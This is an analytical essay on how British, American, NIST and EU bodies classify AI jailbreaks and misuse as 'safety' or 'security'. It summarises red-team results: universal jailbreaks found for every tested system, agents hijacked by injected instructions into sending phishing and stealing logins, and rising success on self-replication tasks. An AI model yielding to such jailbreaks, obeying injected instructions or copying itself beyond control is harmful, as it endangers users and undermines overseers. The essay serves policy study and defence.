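Khlaaf, whose work on risk assessment also separates safety from security, raised a different concern on behalf of the AI Now Institute. Khlaaf saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using advanced AI in defence. An enemy could exploit weaknesses in such models and might also be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks carried out "under the banner of security" could clear the models for use too early, and wanted evaluators kept apart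 from industry partnerships. The worry about independence had some basis in the announcement itself. On the same day, the government published an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, to explore the use of AI in public services.

This objection concerns security in the technical sense of whether an AI system can withstand attack. A body devoted to national security could neglect that, particularly if the government wants to use the system. The institute later broke every system it tested, which is some evidence that its scrutiny is not superficial, but those tests covered misuse by customers, not the reliability of models in military use.

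Security practitioners were less worried about the name than about how strictly officials would apply it. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* that it was risky to sort problems neatly into bias and content. He also feared that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, as in the disputes over social media, when it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, pointed out that some safety work in Britain, such as preventing child sexual abuse material, appeared to be continuing. This fits the press release, in which officials had moved that work under "security" without reducing it.

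Meyer attributed the change largely to politics. That same week, Britain and the United States both declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer thought Britain was aligning itself with the Trump administration, which renamed the American institute a few months later. The timing makes this plausible, but the British government gave other reasons, and a wish to please Washington would not explain why Kyle kept loss of control in the institute's remit.

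### The case for the change

A government spokesperson told SC UK for *More Than a Name* that the institute's mandate was now "crystal clear" and put the institute where the public expected it to be. In his letter, Kyle also appealed to public expectations but gave no evidence of what they were.

Clarity is a better argument for the new name than popularity, but even a supporter could read "security" more broadly than the minister did. Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic welcomed the change in the same article as a pragmatic response to immediate dangers. Her examples included misinformation and the manipulation of public debate, neither of which the government had named in Munich.

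The strongest reason for specialising was already in the 2023 paper, where the department argued that only governments can run tests related to national security because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A university can check whether a chatbot gives different career advice to men and women, but it can't easily check whether a set of weapons instructions would work, and we probably wouldn't want it to publish the result. If the institute has a limited number of skilled staff, it makes sense for them to do what nobody else can. This is a reason to give bias a low priority at the institute, but it doesn't explain who else would have the same access to unreleased models.

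### Staff, money and research after the renaming

The early progress report listed 23 newly recruited technical researchers. By autumn 2026 the AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year and over £15 million in grants for outside researchers. According to the trade association techUK (2025), a Challenge Fund launched in March 2025, the month after the renaming, supported research on testing AI systems' resilience to misuse.

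The criminal misuse team took longer to build. In July 2025, almost five months after Munich, the institute was advertising for a team lead, a research scientist and an engineer. In a post setting out the team's approach, it named cybercrime and impersonation scams as crimes that AI already supports, and expressed concern about realistic synthetic audio, video and images. In its research agenda, it listed criminal misuse as a full research area but described child sexual abuse material as an "emerging area" that it was exploring, which was less advanced than ministers had made it sound.

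The same agenda has areas for societal resilience and for human influence, which covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people. The institute later ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and announced their publication in *Science*. It also runs controlled trials that measure whether people become emotionally dependent on AI. It found that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social contact. Persuasion might be a matter of national security when it is used for foreign propaganda, but it is a stretch to say the same of emotional dependence on a chatbot.

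Much of the societal work that Meyer thought had ended therefore continued under different headings. Summerfield, who was hired to lead that work, is now one of the institute's two research directors. Bias is the exception. The institute's website lists neither bias nor discrimination among its example research areas, which suggests that the institute took this part of Kyle's instruction seriously.

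The institute also continued its work on the models' own behaviour. Its website lists alignment, control (how to oversee systems that don't behave as intended) and autonomy alongside cyber misuse and safeguards. In one set of tests, researchers gave models simplified versions of the tasks a system would need to perform to copy itself across the internet. The best success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though the institute thought models were still unlikely to copy themselves in real conditions. Nobody in these tests is trying to misuse the model, so by the definitions of Lin and colleagues, a good part of the institute's work is AI safety.

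### How long it takes to break a safeguard

The AI Security Institute's most direct evidence on content misuse is in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published in December 2025 after two years of testing more than 30 systems. The institute's red teamers record how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak.

They found a jailbreak for every system they tested. The jailbroken models were almost as accurate as similarly capable models without safeguards.

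In one test of requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known weakness in an AI system's safeguards. Six months later, a test of another system's safeguards on the same subject took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described such progress as "huge strides". But the comparison covers only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects, and the institute stressed that progress elsewhere had been much more limited.

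Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute gives two reasons for the difference. Companies build some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, for one subject only. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to block, and far more people have a good reason to ask about breaking into computers than about making a pathogen more dangerous. Safeguards were uneven even within a single subject, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

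Biological weapons, the best-defended subject, were among the first that Kyle named in Munich. The institute's new name can't have caused the stronger safeguards, because companies had their own reasons to worry about these weapons and the institute had been testing for them since 2023. But the figures do show that concentrating on the gravest harms can greatly improve the safeguards against them while the rest of a usage policy remains easy to get around. A government that looks only at the gravest harms will overestimate how well safeguards work overall.

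More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Resistance seemed to depend on how much effort a company put into its defences. Models that people can download are harder to protect, since users can easily remove the refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer can't repair a copy it no longer hosts. Davies found them 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

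The institute points out that a successful jailbreak is not a measure of harm, because the answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. It therefore separately studied how much models add to what people can do. People without a scientific background wrote laboratory procedures for recovering a virus, some with the help of advanced models and others with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible procedure were 4.7 times higher for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, but the result is still hard to reconcile with Willison's 2024 view that jailbreaks mostly produce embarrassing screenshots.

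The *Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, and the best safeguards have since improved. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes tests of four leading models in July 2026. The testers estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. They found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold. Safeguards still varied between companies, as the institute had reported earlier. FAR.AI ranks models by their protections against dangerous help and, like Kyle, calls this "security".

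### The institute's position in autumn 2026

The institute depends on companies to show it their models voluntarily, which worked well for a time. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In March the AI minister, Narayan, had told Parliament that the institute's tests had revealed many vulnerabilities in AI models (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute has also proposed a scheme for outsiders to report safeguard bypasses.

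In September the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that access resumed after 17 days but conclude that the institute can no longer take it for granted. They still consider the institute highly effective and would like it to help build a British industry of independent AI testers. They think this would need a political decision to widen the institute's mandate, because it goes beyond what they call its current remit as a security research body.

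A House of Commons committee reached a similar judgement in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls the institute's work invaluable but lists ten gaps in the British framework for AI safety. These include the lack of any legal power to obtain models for testing and the lack of national definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. The committee also lists five approaches that may be needed together, one of which is making it a crime to misuse models for harm. The report's subtitle is "AI safety and security", and a Cabinet Office announcement about the institute's leadership two months earlier also used both words.

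By the end of that month the prime minister was using the word "safety" in speeches again. The institute had written to Andy Burnham on 29 November that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), it also believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control them. The Munich press release had not mentioned this risk.

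Burnham responded with a plan for an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and asked the institute to publish details of new standards for discussion. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also mentions £500 million from the Budget for testing advanced AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham's four principles are mostly about human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. Misuse appears only in the last principle, that AI should be a force for good and "kept out of the hands of bad actors".

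## The American renaming and the objection to the word safety

The United States removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute on 3 June 2025, less than four months after Britain did the same. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the change because NIST is part of his department. The institute was already in a weak position. In February, Fortune (2025) had covered reports of firings there, just after its director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced her departure.

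### What the Commerce Department announced

Lutnick gave his main reason in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). For too long, he said, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and these standards would no longer limit innovators. He then promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard Kennedy School the next day, found this language somewhat contradictory. Perhaps Lutnick accepted national security as a reason for testing models but thought officials had stretched it too far. He gave no example of the censorship, so it is hard to tell which standards he meant.

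He gave a different reason at an awards evening the same day. The Georgetown Dish, a local news site, quotes him as calling AI safety "sort of an opinion-based model". He said Commerce, by contrast, was "the standards department" and did especially well at cyber security. The Washington AI Network, which hosted the evening, reports in *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) that he described the new centre as a place where people go voluntarily for analysis and standards.

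The department gave CAISI six duties:

- to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- to make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security
- to assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition
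- to look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in)
- to work on testing with other agencies, among them the defence and energy departments and the intelligence services
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology

Content misuse falls mainly under the second duty. The department told CAISI to focus there on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A model that helps a user write malware or grow a pathogen is clearly covered. Fraud scripts and sexual images of real people are not on the list, although "such as" means they could be included.

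Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The Washington AI Network wrote that President Trump was closing the old institute. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie wrote that the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. MacKenzie's description seems more accurate for weapons and cyber-attacks, since CAISI stayed inside NIST and would keep testing models for dangerous capabilities.

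### The censorship objection

Lutnick did not explain how safety work leads to censorship, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A safeguard limits what a model will write, and somebody has to decide where to set the limit. People disagree about this for political reasons on subjects such as hate speech or misinformation. If a government institute tests models for "safety", and developers adjust them to do well, officials can influence what millions of people read without passing a law. Calling this "safety" then makes a decision about acceptable opinion look technical. Sestito, the head of HiddenLayer, had feared in February that this view would spread.

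The objection is strongest where the content is legal and people disagree about whether it is harmful, as they often do with hate speech. Its strength also depends on who sets the rule. A company may forbid erotic chat on its own service, as Anthropic does, but if a government agency had pressed for that rule, the charge of censorship would be reasonable.

The censorship objection is much weaker for working malware or instructions for growing a virus, because refusing to provide them suppresses hardly any opinion. Lutnick's department evidently agreed, since it told CAISI to test for these dangers. The objection therefore applies to only some of the content misuse that the word "safety" had covered.

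Lutnick's preference for standards over opinions has a similar limit. Anyone who tests a model's resistance to jailbreaks must first choose which requests count as malicious and how much of an answer counts as help. People still have to make those choices when they write a standard, although writing them down has the advantage of making them public and repeatable.

### What the critics feared losing

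By July, Carvao had a harsher view of the renaming. He argued that language is never neutral in AI governance, and that the new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. Green-Lowe, a critic of the reported firings, had told Fortune in February that the institute was "the only office protecting us against catastrophe".

That month Axios also suggested that a narrow approach might leave out ethical concerns such as bias. The list of duties supports this concern more than the fear about catastrophe, since it still includes biological and chemical weapons but not discrimination. The department named no other body to handle the harms it left out. Loss of control is also missing, which supports Carvao's point about long-term risk. Sestito doubted that new names would change much in either direction, because he thought everything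 done so far had been "largely ineffective anyway".

Britain and the United States therefore dropped the word "safety" for partly different reasons. Both wanted their institutes to concentrate on weapons and cyber-attacks and to keep out of arguments about speech. But Kyle presented the British change as a sharper focus on work the institute already did, and added crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse to these priorities. Lutnick accused earlier officials of censorship and added economic competition, including a duty to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards.

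### How CAISI classified jailbreaks

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is good evidence of how the centre classified content misuse after "safety" was dropped from its name. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models, and the centre published its results on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies.

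In the jailbreak test, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests made using a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI treated this as a security result. NIST summarised the evaluation under performance, cost, security and adoption, and the word "safety" does not appear in its announcement. NIST put jailbreaking next to agent hijacking, its name for prompt injection against an AI agent. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that drew them away from the user's task. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole users' login details. The security heading therefore covered attacks on safeguards by users as well as attacks on users by third parties, much as Lin and colleagues had recommended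 that June.

News coverage also used the vocabulary of computer security. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, described the models as more vulnerable to hacking. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that called Chinese models "easier to subvert".

The comparison has limits. NIST's announcement gives no figure for the same requests without a jailbreak, so a reader can't tell how many of the 94% would have been answered anyway. Some responses may also have been wrong or useless. And NIST had an interest in the result, which Lutnick offered as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. These limits probably don't explain a gap as wide as 94% to 8%. But the 8% for American models is for a common technique, and the British institute's experts had much more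 success with new attacks.

CAISI dealt with "censorship" separately. In June, Lutnick had used the word for restrictions on American developers, but in September it meant the Chinese Communist Party's influence on what a model tells its users. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, NIST found that the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. This measures political bias, which Kyle had removed from the British institute's remit. The American government still examined the politics of AI output when a foreign state might be shaping it, and in July 2025 Trump had also signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

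### From "security" to "safeguards"

CAISI later changed its classification. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on another Chinese model that anyone can download, covers agent hijacking in a chapter called "Agent Security" and jailbreaks under "Safeguards".

The testers also separated jailbreaks from plain compliance this time. They put 30 malicious requests about cyber-attacks to each model, first as they stood and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. On sensitive biological questions it complied more often than the American models, again with and without a jailbreak. (The biology test measured compliance and detail, and did not check whether the answers were correct.)

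They then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and it never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with cyber-attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. Testing only jailbreaks would have missed this and made GLM-5.2 seem fairly well protected.

CAISI's results show only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts, not what happens after a user removes its refusals. "Safeguards" suits this kind of testing because it describes what the testers examined, and they did not have to decide whether a failure belonged to safety or to security.

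### The executive order of June 2026

Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Neither the order nor the DeepSeek announcement contains the word "safety".

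Most of the order concerns the defence of computer systems. For example, it tells agencies to strengthen their networks and has the Treasury lead the creation of a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also sets up classified tests of the most advanced models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

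The threshold depends on what a model can do, regardless of how well its safeguards hold. The order does not mention jailbreaks or biological or chemical weapons, so it is narrower than CAISI's duties of the year before. It deals with misuse mainly by prosecuting users. The attorney general must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. Someone who gets a fraud script from a chatbot but never breaks into a computer falls outside that priority. In the same month, the government went beyond prosecution and imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after a jailbreak report.

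The order doesn't name CAISI. The commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is one of several officials whom the lead agencies must consult. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. If the centre publishes nothing more, outsiders will have no new documents like the two evaluations to help them judge how it classifies misuse.

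The centre was also renamed a second time, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which he considers more accurate, although some still use the old term, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). This change has no obvious bearing on content misuse. Work on dangerous chemistry continued under the new name. In October the company Scale published a benchmark, DualChem, through a partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a way to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

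### The international network

The international group that both institutes belong to also dropped "safety" from its name. Ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union, set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

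In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, officials attributed the change to evolving priorities and the need for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. Narayan spoke of making trust "the foundation of progress", and the AI Security Institute wrote of the need for shared ways to understand AI systems. None of these official reasons concerned censorship or national security. By then one leading member had "security" in its institute's name and another had "standards and innovation", so a name about measurement was probably easier for everyone to accept, although the officials did not say so.

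## How NIST and the EU code classify jailbreaks

CAISI reported jailbreaks under different headings in 2025 and 2026, but its parent agency, NIST, publishes a formal taxonomy of attacks on AI that gives jailbreaks a category. In Europe, a code of practice that helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act has a "Safety and Security" chapter, with separate duties for safety and security.

NIST and the EU code classify jailbreaking differently, but they can both be right because they are sorting different things. NIST lists jailbreaking as an attack in a guide to securing AI, which sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. The EU code sorts the precautions that developers must take, and it puts resistance to jailbreaking under safety.

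### Why three goals were not enough

NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data. It classifies them partly by what the attacker wants. Three of the attacker goals closely follow the information-security triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with privacy in place of confidentiality. An attack on integrity, for example, makes a system produce wrong or manipulated output, such as a false summary of a document.

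For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues added a fourth goal, abuse. They say little about why the other three were not enough, but it is probably because jailbreaks fit them poorly. Integrity comes closest, but the victims in NIST's examples of integrity attacks are mostly people deceived by output they trust. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get malware receives the output they wanted, and the victim is whoever they later attack with it.

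This problem hardly arises with predictive AI, such as a system that recognises road signs, because a criminal has little use for its output. In its summary of the taxonomy, NIST lists misuse attacks only for generative systems.

### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

In the January 2024 edition, abuse means that an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". Vassilev and colleagues give hate speech, media that incites violence and malicious code as examples, and elsewhere add misinformation, propaganda, sexual content and phishing messages. A social network's rules could cover many of these. Weapons instructions are not among the examples. They define a jailbreak as an attack that uses prompt injection to get around a model's "safety and moderation features", so NIST's first account of the problem draws on security, safety and moderation.

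The next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025 with new co-authors, including one from the US AI Safety Institute and one from Britain's newly renamed AI Security Institute. It changed the category's name to "misuse enablement" and defined it as "circumvention of technical restrictions imposed by the AI system's owner on its use". The restrictions can be the developer's standing instructions or refusal training.

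The definition changed along with the name. The 2024 version depended on what the attacker wanted to do with the system, which is close to the intent test that Lin and colleagues later proposed. The 2025 version depends on whether somebody deliberately got around a barrier, as Qi and colleagues had recommended, so a curious student and a criminal who use the same jailbreak now count as carrying out the same attack.

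The new definition also excludes cases where a model complies with a plain request for malware, because the user has not circumvented anything. GLM-5.2's compliance in CAISI's browser tests would not count as misuse enablement under this definition, though the 2024 wording could have covered it.

The 2025 edition no longer defines the category by a list of harms. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the same techniques often work on different models and for different kinds of misuse, so they can classify the techniques without deciding which content a developer ought to forbid. This largely avoids the censorship objection, because the owner sets the restriction and NIST only describes how people get past it. But a jailbreak for erotic chat and one for a pathogen recipe belong to the same category, and the taxonomy does not help in deciding which to fix first.

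The 2025 edition also moved attacks by third parties from abuse to availability, integrity and privacy. In 2024, abuse included fraud, malware and manipulation carried out through instructions hidden in material that a model reads. In one experiment, researchers used this method to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Vassilev and colleagues now treat a hidden instruction that uses jailbreaking techniques to take over somebody else's assistant as an integrity attack, and a user's jailbreak to get forbidden content as misuse. This is roughly Willison's distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaking.

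They also stopped defining every jailbreak as a prompt injection, and now class jailbreaks as "direct prompting attacks", a broader category that covers any attack the system's main user makes through prompts. Some of the older vocabulary remains. The index still lists prompt injection as the only entry under "Misuse Violations", and the keywords include "abuse". The taxonomy may well change again. In slides from 2025, Vassilev described it as maintained annually, and NIST's catalogue entry for the report by Vassilev and colleagues notes an error on the first page of the index, for correction in a future revision.

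### Whether NIST calls jailbreaks a security problem

The taxonomy is meant to help people secure AI systems, but Vassilev and colleagues write that resistance to attacks such as jailbreaks may matter "beyond the remit of security, such as in AI safety". For AI safety, they cite NIST's own draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. They don't treat their field as a branch of either safety or security, and they leave the exact relationship for future work.

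Their recommended defences also come from all three fields. They include safety training, testing the model with automated and expert attacks, and filters that detect harmful conversations. A company can also monitor its users, check their identities and ban those who seem malicious, which is ordinary trust-and-safety work. Other measures, such as removing dangerous material from the training data, limit what a successful jailbreak can extract.

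### The EU code's two commitments

According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including AI companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing it is voluntary for developers. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states are represented, have confirmed that the code is an adequate tool for complying with the AI Act.

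The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with "systemic risk", which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Two of its ten commitments divide the work of reducing that risk.

Commitment 5 requires appropriate safety mitigations, which includes their being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". A fine-tuning attack retrains a model to remove its refusals. Examples of mitigations are filtering the training data, monitoring requests and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users.

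Commitment 6, on security mitigations, requires signatories to provide an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". It covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and model theft.

The EU code puts resistance to jailbreaks under safety and protection of the model's weights under security. In the code, security protects the model from people who would steal or leak it, and safety protects the public from what the model might do or help somebody do. The drafters weren't separating accidents from attacks, since both commitments assume a deliberate adversary.

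Other organisations have adopted the division. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, published a template for companies' safety frameworks that lists safety and security mitigations separately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) put both sets of requirements under one heading, "Mitigation Measures", when it compared the code with the frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Outside the code, people still use "safety" and "security" more loosely. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the whole chapter explains how developers should "test and secure" their models against foreseeable harms.

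### A jailbreak that yields weapons advice

Suppose a company releases a capable model, and months later a user jailbreaks it and gets detailed advice on growing a dangerous pathogen.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies jailbreaking a model to elicit harmful content as misuse enablement by a direct prompting attack. The guidance is voluntary, and NIST states that it creates no legal requirement. Vassilev and colleagues list defences but do not recommend how much risk a company should accept. A company can decide which of the defences to adopt.

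NIST requires no evidence either, but the taxonomy explains how much the available evidence is worth. Tests show how vulnerable a model is at one moment, and they may miss weaknesses that an attacker with more time, money or luck would find. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer therefore doesn't remove the weakness. When NIST announced the 2024 edition, Vassilev said that anyone who claimed to have solved the theoretical problems of securing AI was "selling snake oil". He and his colleagues still think tests are worthwhile, since closing off the easier routes may put a successful attack beyond the effort or ability of most people.

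Nobody checks what the company does with this advice, at least under the taxonomy. CAISI may test the model, but under separate voluntary agreements.

If the company has signed the EU code, its duties began before the jailbreak. The code (Samwald et al.) requires it to identify the systemic risks, test the model and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests can include red teaming and studies of how much the model helps people. The company must define levels of risk by what the model can do, and decide in advance what it will accept. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for the possibility that somebody will circumvent the safeguards. It may release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

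"Sufficiently robust" must allow for some successful jailbreaks, since Britain's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbreak in our example therefore doesn't prove that the company breached the code. The company may have expected it and relied on other safeguards, such as monitoring accounts, to keep the risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, would have to examine the company's reasoning as well as the transcript.

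The company has to set out that reasoning in a report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report has to contain:

- the reasons why the company considers the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- every safety mitigation, how it meets the requirement of robustness, and its limitations
- a comparison of the risks with the mitigations in place and with the model's full capabilities drawn out
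- the results of relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
- any available reports by independent evaluators who took part in the testing

After release, the company normally has to give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety mitigations, so they can study what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Samwald and colleagues call the procedure for reporting these findings "responsible vulnerability disclosure", a term from computer security, even though the findings may concern safety mitigations.

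Once the company learns of our jailbreak, it must consider whether the jailbreak seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. If so, it must update the report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the company must act before continuing, for example by strengthening the safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. The company makes these judgements first, and it has an interest in deciding that one jailbreak changes little.

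Separate deadlines apply if somebody is hurt. The company must report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. It must later add an analysis of the causes, including any circumvention of its safeguards. If the user obtained the text but did nothing with it, these deadlines don't apply, but the company may still have to revise its report on the model.

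The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means, and signing doesn't conclusively prove it. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce these rules by requesting information, obtaining access to models or having them recalled. Our jailbreak could now lead to an official investigation in the EU, whereas NIST's taxonomy provides only advice.

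### Would calling it security change the duty?

Most of this contrast comes from the legal status of the two documents. NIST's guidance would be just as voluntary if the taxonomy had "safety" in its title. In the EU code, however, the choice of word has practical effects because the two commitments carry different exemptions and requirements.

The drafters, Samwald and colleagues, could have put jailbreaks under security. Recital 115 of the AI Act, which they cite as part of the legal basis for Commitment 6, mentions the circumvention of safety measures alongside leaks and theft when it describes cybersecurity protection. Following that grouping would have changed at least three things.

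If the EU code had put jailbreak resistance under Commitment 6 instead of Commitment 5, a company would have had no duty to resist jailbreaks when its model was less capable than some model that anyone can download. Commitment 6 exempts such models, unlike Commitment 5, presumably because there is little point in guarding a model when a better one is free. A wrongdoer could likewise use the free model instead of jailbreaking a commercial one, although a novice may find a chatbot much easier to use than a downloaded model. The exemption would also cover more commercial models as free ones improved.

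The duty would also have ended when the company published the model's weights. This makes sense for theft, but it would remove the requirement just when users became able to retrain the model to remove its refusals. The safety commitment continues after publication, and companies must consider how they release a model when choosing safeguards. This doesn't guarantee that any safeguard can work on a model that users control.

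The third change would have made the duty stricter. Under Commitment 6, a company must define a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. Commitment 5 has no equivalent, so a company can call its safeguards "sufficiently robust" without specifying whether they should stop a casual user or a trained biologist with several weeks to spare. The company may cover this in the risk scenarios that the code requires elsewhere, but an explicit goal would be easier for the AI Office to check. The code could add this requirement to Commitment 5 and still treat jailbreaks as a safety problem.

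The two documents also cover different kinds of content misuse. Commitment 5 covers a model that gives dangerous help in response to a plain request, because training a model to refuse is a safety mitigation. NIST's category applies only when someone has circumvented a restriction, but it includes any forbidden content, however minor. The EU chapter is limited to systemic risk, so a jailbreak that produces one fraud script or a fake sexual image of a private person would normally fall outside it, although the EU has since banned "nudification" apps separately.

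## Which company bug bounties accept jailbreaks

A bug bounty is a company's offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in its products and report them privately. Bounties are common in computer security, where they give hackers a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Every bounty has a scope, which lists the findings the company will and won't consider. To write the scope, the company has to decide what counts as a vulnerability, which team will read the reports and how much a finding is worth. The scope is therefore evidence of how the company classifies jailbreaks in practice, though imperfect evidence, since a company may exclude something only because it lacks the staff to sort the reports.

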